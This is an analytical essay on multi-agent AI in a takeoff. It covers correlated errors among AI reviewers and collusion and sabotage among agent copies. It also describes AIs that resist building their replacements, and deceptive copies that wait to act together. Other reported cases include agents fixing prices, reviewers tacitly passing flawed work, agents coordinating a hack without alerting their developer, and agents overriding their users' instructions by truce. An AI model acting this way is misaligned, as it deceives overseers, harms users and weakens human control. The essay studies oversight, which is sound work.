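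Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a scenario in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerously capable before it can solve its own alignment problem. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates why Salib's argument isn't fully reassuring. An AI might refuse to build a successor and still use its existing abilities to deceive people, break into computers or gather resources. Salib agrees that AIs could be seriously dangerous without self-improvement, and presents the argument as a reason to pay more attention to those risks.

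Spawning widens this gap. Salib notes that people could break through the plateau by running millions of human-level AIs that coordinate freely and together simulate a superintelligence. An AI with enough chips could do the same. If it took the successor alignment problem seriously, it would have an extra reason to prefer copies of itself, because they would let it do more without the risk of a training run.

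### Which created agents the argument covers

The argument that an AI would avoid creating agents it cannot trust is strongest when an AI with lasting goals of its own can choose whether to train a more capable successor. It barely applies to a temporary copy. A lasting sub-agent falls somewhere between, and its creator's caution would probably depend on how long the agent runs, how much it controls, and whether anyone can shut it down. By limiting an agent's running time and control and keeping a way to shut it down, an AI could delegate a good deal to agents it only partly trusts.

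During a takeoff, an AI's distrust could therefore slow the training of new models without reducing the supply of research labour. A company could have a million copies that are willing to do research but reluctant to finish the system meant to replace them. There is no current evidence of such reluctance, though Hao and Ho's experiment suggests that developers could accidentally create some of the attachment behind it just by teaching a model what it is.

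## Whether many created agents act as one

An AI may have little reason to distrust copies of itself, but people still have to decide how far to trust them. A company with a thousand research agents would probably have some of them review the others' work, since its staff couldn't read it all. If the reviewers catch errors the others miss, a large team may be slower but safer than a single agent, and one faulty agent is unlikely to misdirect the whole project. But if all the agents share the same goals and blind spots, they are effectively one agent that can do more work.

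Suppose each reviewer misses one dangerous mistake in ten. Three reviewers whose misses are independent would together miss one in a thousand, but if they always overlook the same mistakes, they would still miss one in ten.

Two copies can make the same mistake without working towards the same outcome, and copies with the same aim can still get in each other's way.

### Why most AI systems might be alike

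There is an economic argument for expecting a homogeneous takeoff, in which most AI systems are similar. A company that has paid to train a frontier model can afford to run many copies of it, and adapting that model to a new job is cheaper than training another. Most other organizations would rather rent the model than build their own. A rival that trains its own has good reason to copy a method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. If the first model helps build the next, it may also pass on some of its tendencies.

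If this is right, the AI systems in a takeoff would all be about equally aligned with what people want, whether the takeoff was fast or slow and whether one company or several led. There would be little risk of a war between well-aligned and badly aligned AIs, because the two would rarely exist at the same time. But people might also get less warning, because deceptive copies with a common goal could wait until they could all act at once. In a mixed population, a deceptive AI might act too early, to avoid being replaced by a system with other goals, and get caught.

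The argument is stronger for algorithms than for goals. Companies fine-tune models on different data for different jobs, and a model's behaviour may depend heavily on that last stage, though fine-tuning might only steer a general model towards a task without changing its goals. A deceptive model might also be bad at deception, which would warn people. Two copies that each try to please their own user will be opponents if their users are opponents.

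Agents also differ in their tasks, their memories and the people they work for. People who think of intelligence as plural expect these differences to matter.

Using models from several developers may add less variety than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In one set of benchmark results, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. The overlap was larger for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models become more similar as they become more capable. If that continues, AI reviewers will become less independent during a takeoff, just as their work gets harder for people to check.

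### How many opinions a team has

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent judgement a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and calculated the number of effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

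Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The measured φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% by voting.

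The same formula shows what happens to larger panels.

| Average correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 votes | 9 votes | 1,000 votes |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the correlation Kohli measured, going from nine reviewers to a thousand adds the equivalent of less than half an independent vote. The formula applies to agents who give opinions on the same question, so it doesn't imply that a thousand agents do only the work of 2.6. Agents who divide up a job can each contribute something different.

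Two reviewers approve a mistake only if both miss it. If each accepts a share p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, that share is 1% if their errors are uncorrelated and 4.2% if ρ is 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving each reviewer's error rate reduces it to 2%. In this example, making the reviewers more accurate helps more than making their errors less correlated.

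*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found much the same with 15 open-weight models. The study used probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore consider how good the reviewer is before considering who made it.

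Reviewers can also run the code, repeat the experiment, or have Lean check a proof, and the result doesn't depend on what they believe. It is harder to check this way whether a new model has acceptable goals.

Even when a team's members have the right information between them, the team may not use it. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a decision where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of people make this mistake too. In a large research team, the one sub-agent that has noticed a safety problem might not report it, or might report it but fail to convince the others.

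### Copies as researchers

In experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026, copies often made the same choices. In an early version of its game-building test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 gave their working branch of the code exactly the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

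Agents that behave alike can fail to work together. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117. A single mind controlling all the agents would have made them take turns.

Research suffers when copies think alike, because a second researcher is useful partly for having different ideas. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers compared two teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each member of only one team its own research direction. They had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven types. The team without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few types, while the other kept exploring more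 widely, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The directions didn't need much detail; Anthropic describes the prompts as only slightly different from one another and intentionally ambiguous.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two varied agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. The agents ran on small models and answered benchmark questions by voting or debating. On school mathematics problems, debating teams of eight got 75.4% right when the agents had the same persona and 85.7% when they had different ones. The underlying models were the same in both cases. With only two agents, different personas made the result slightly worse.

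Copies may differ more on longer tasks. In *AgentFugue* (2026), up to eight copies of one model shared their findings while searching the web for answers to hard questions. The agents' average accuracy rose until the team had about five members, then levelled off. But the agents kept taking different paths, and their combined answer kept improving as the team grew. Each agent also needed fewer searches because it could build on what the others had found.

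Every search result changes what an agent has in its context, so small early differences between copies can grow. The loss from thinking alike is probably worst at the start of a project, when the copies choose what to try, and an orchestrator can reduce it then just by assigning them different directions. This would raise λ in the growth equation, so correlated thinking limits research by many copies less than the voting results suggest. Naam's worry that some ideas would not occur to any copy still applies.

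### Same interests, clashing instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods in the same market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

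The agents were supposed to compete, but they all gained from high prices. Agents that check one another could be in a similar position. If a researcher and its reviewer both score better when work passes review, neither has much reason to point out problems, and they could reach that arrangement without exchanging a message. Agents have also cooperated without instructions outside such games. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the hacking of another company. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

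Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers that couldn't communicate, using cheap models from four developers. Sellers captured 79% of the extra profit from a monopoly when all four ran on Claude, 72% on Gemini, 24% on DeepSeek and none on GPT, where prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall. Only the market with one seller running on each developer's model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini tended to raise collusion, and adding Claude tended to lower it.

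Differences in the agents' circumstances had a clearer effect in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026). Similar agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7% when some had better data. Having more sellers also broke up the collusion, but mixing larger and smaller models didn't. Together with Lee's results, this suggests that a developer who wants agents to check one another should pay at least as much attention to each agent's information and incentives as to its model.

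The same models that collude can also work against one another. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model and let the copies work for up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though the agents often locked out their rivals before making peace. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or were still unsettled at the end.

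In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents made a truce by agreeing to a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. This was a sensible way to end a pointless conflict, but it also meant the agents decided among themselves whose instructions to follow. In other runs they asked for a person to step in, which left the decision with people.

Identical models therefore colluded when their interests matched and worked against each other when their instructions conflicted, so neither "one mind" nor "checks and balances" describes them in general. An orchestrator's sub-agents will usually act more like one mind, because their instructions come from one source and serve one project. But a developer can create opposition by telling some copies to find fault with the others' work, and the conflict test suggests that copies will pursue opposed instructions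 vigorously. However, instructions don't change the weights, so a copy may search hard for mistakes and still miss the ones it would have made itself. If training has given every copy the same hidden goal, telling half of them to act as critics may not remove it.

### Institutions among agents

Evans and colleagues propose governing AI agents with institutions like the courts, audits and elections that societies use to limit the damage from people's bias and dishonesty. They think that correcting models one at a time with human feedback can't scale to billions of agents, and that what an agent is matters less than whether it can carry out a defined role. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. In government, they imagine AI systems with different built-in values checking one another and companies' systems, with people still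 involved. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

The evidence on correlated errors counts against the claim that roles matter more than who fills them. If the judge, both attorneys and the jury run on the same model, they may all overlook the same point. Anthropic notes another gap: agents can't lose a reputation or take a dispute to court, and their colleagues won't remember how they behaved. A sub-agent that stops after ten minutes also has little reason to care about a penalty next week.

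In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether enforced rules can change how agents behave as a group. Pairs of agents ran competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. The study compared three versions of this market, with 90 runs each, and half of the pairings combined models from different developers. With no rules, severe collusion, in which the firms divided the market between them, occurred in 50% of runs. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. The third version had public rules that listed violations and penalties. Software checked the market's results for signs of collusion, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, although the software never directly altered the agents' decisions.

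This is good evidence that enforcement can work where instructions fail, at least when the misconduct leaves traces. If two firms split a market, their figures reveal it, but a reviewer that lets a flawed experiment through may leave no evidence of whether it did so deliberately or by mistake. The agents in the test also played many rounds for profit, so a fine reduced what they were trying to maximize.

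Reviews and appeals in such institutions take time. If each round of research has to wait for them, they lengthen the part of the round that agents can't divide among themselves. That could slow a takeoff and give people more chances to intervene, but it also gives a company racing its rivals a reason to skip these steps. Evans and colleagues' idea of separate institutions checking one another addresses this problem better than a review system that the company runs itself and can switch off.

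### How one flaw reaches every successor

Shared errors matter most when copies of a model help train the next one. The copies may write its training examples, grade its answers and decide which data to filter out. If they all have the same quirk, there are no differing judgments to dilute it, and the agents that check the data would have trouble noticing it.

A harmless case shows how a quirk can spread. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors with GPT-5.1, and the habit grew across model generations. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports the company's explanation that a reward meant to train a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI found this preference in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit then spread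 beyond that personality. OpenAI said later training can reinforce a style elsewhere, especially when it reuses outputs that earned a reward. The company had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

That delay would matter more in a fast takeoff. Suppose developers need six months to notice a flaw and trace it. If each generation takes six months, one successor may inherit the flaw before they can fix it, but if each takes one month, six successors may inherit it. A dangerous flaw could also be much harder to notice than a fondness for goblins.

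Reading the training data might not be enough to catch a trait passed from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats too. As the paper's title suggests, the effect may come from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so the experiments are weak evidence about the full training of a frontier model.

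Homogeneity also has advantages. Developers can learn a lot about every copy by testing one, and can correct every copy by correcting one model. Suppose each newly trained model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model has a 99% chance of having no flawed agents and a 1% chance of having a thousand. If it instead ran a hundred copies each of ten independently trained models, it would have almost a 10% chance of at least one flawed model, but hundreds of sound agents would nearly always be working alongside the flawed ones.

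The mixture is safer only if the sound agents can recognize the flaw and stop it from reaching the next model. It is also expensive, because the company would have to train or rent ten models good enough to do the work. Even models from different developers share many of their errors, so ten of them would provide less protection than ten fully independent models.
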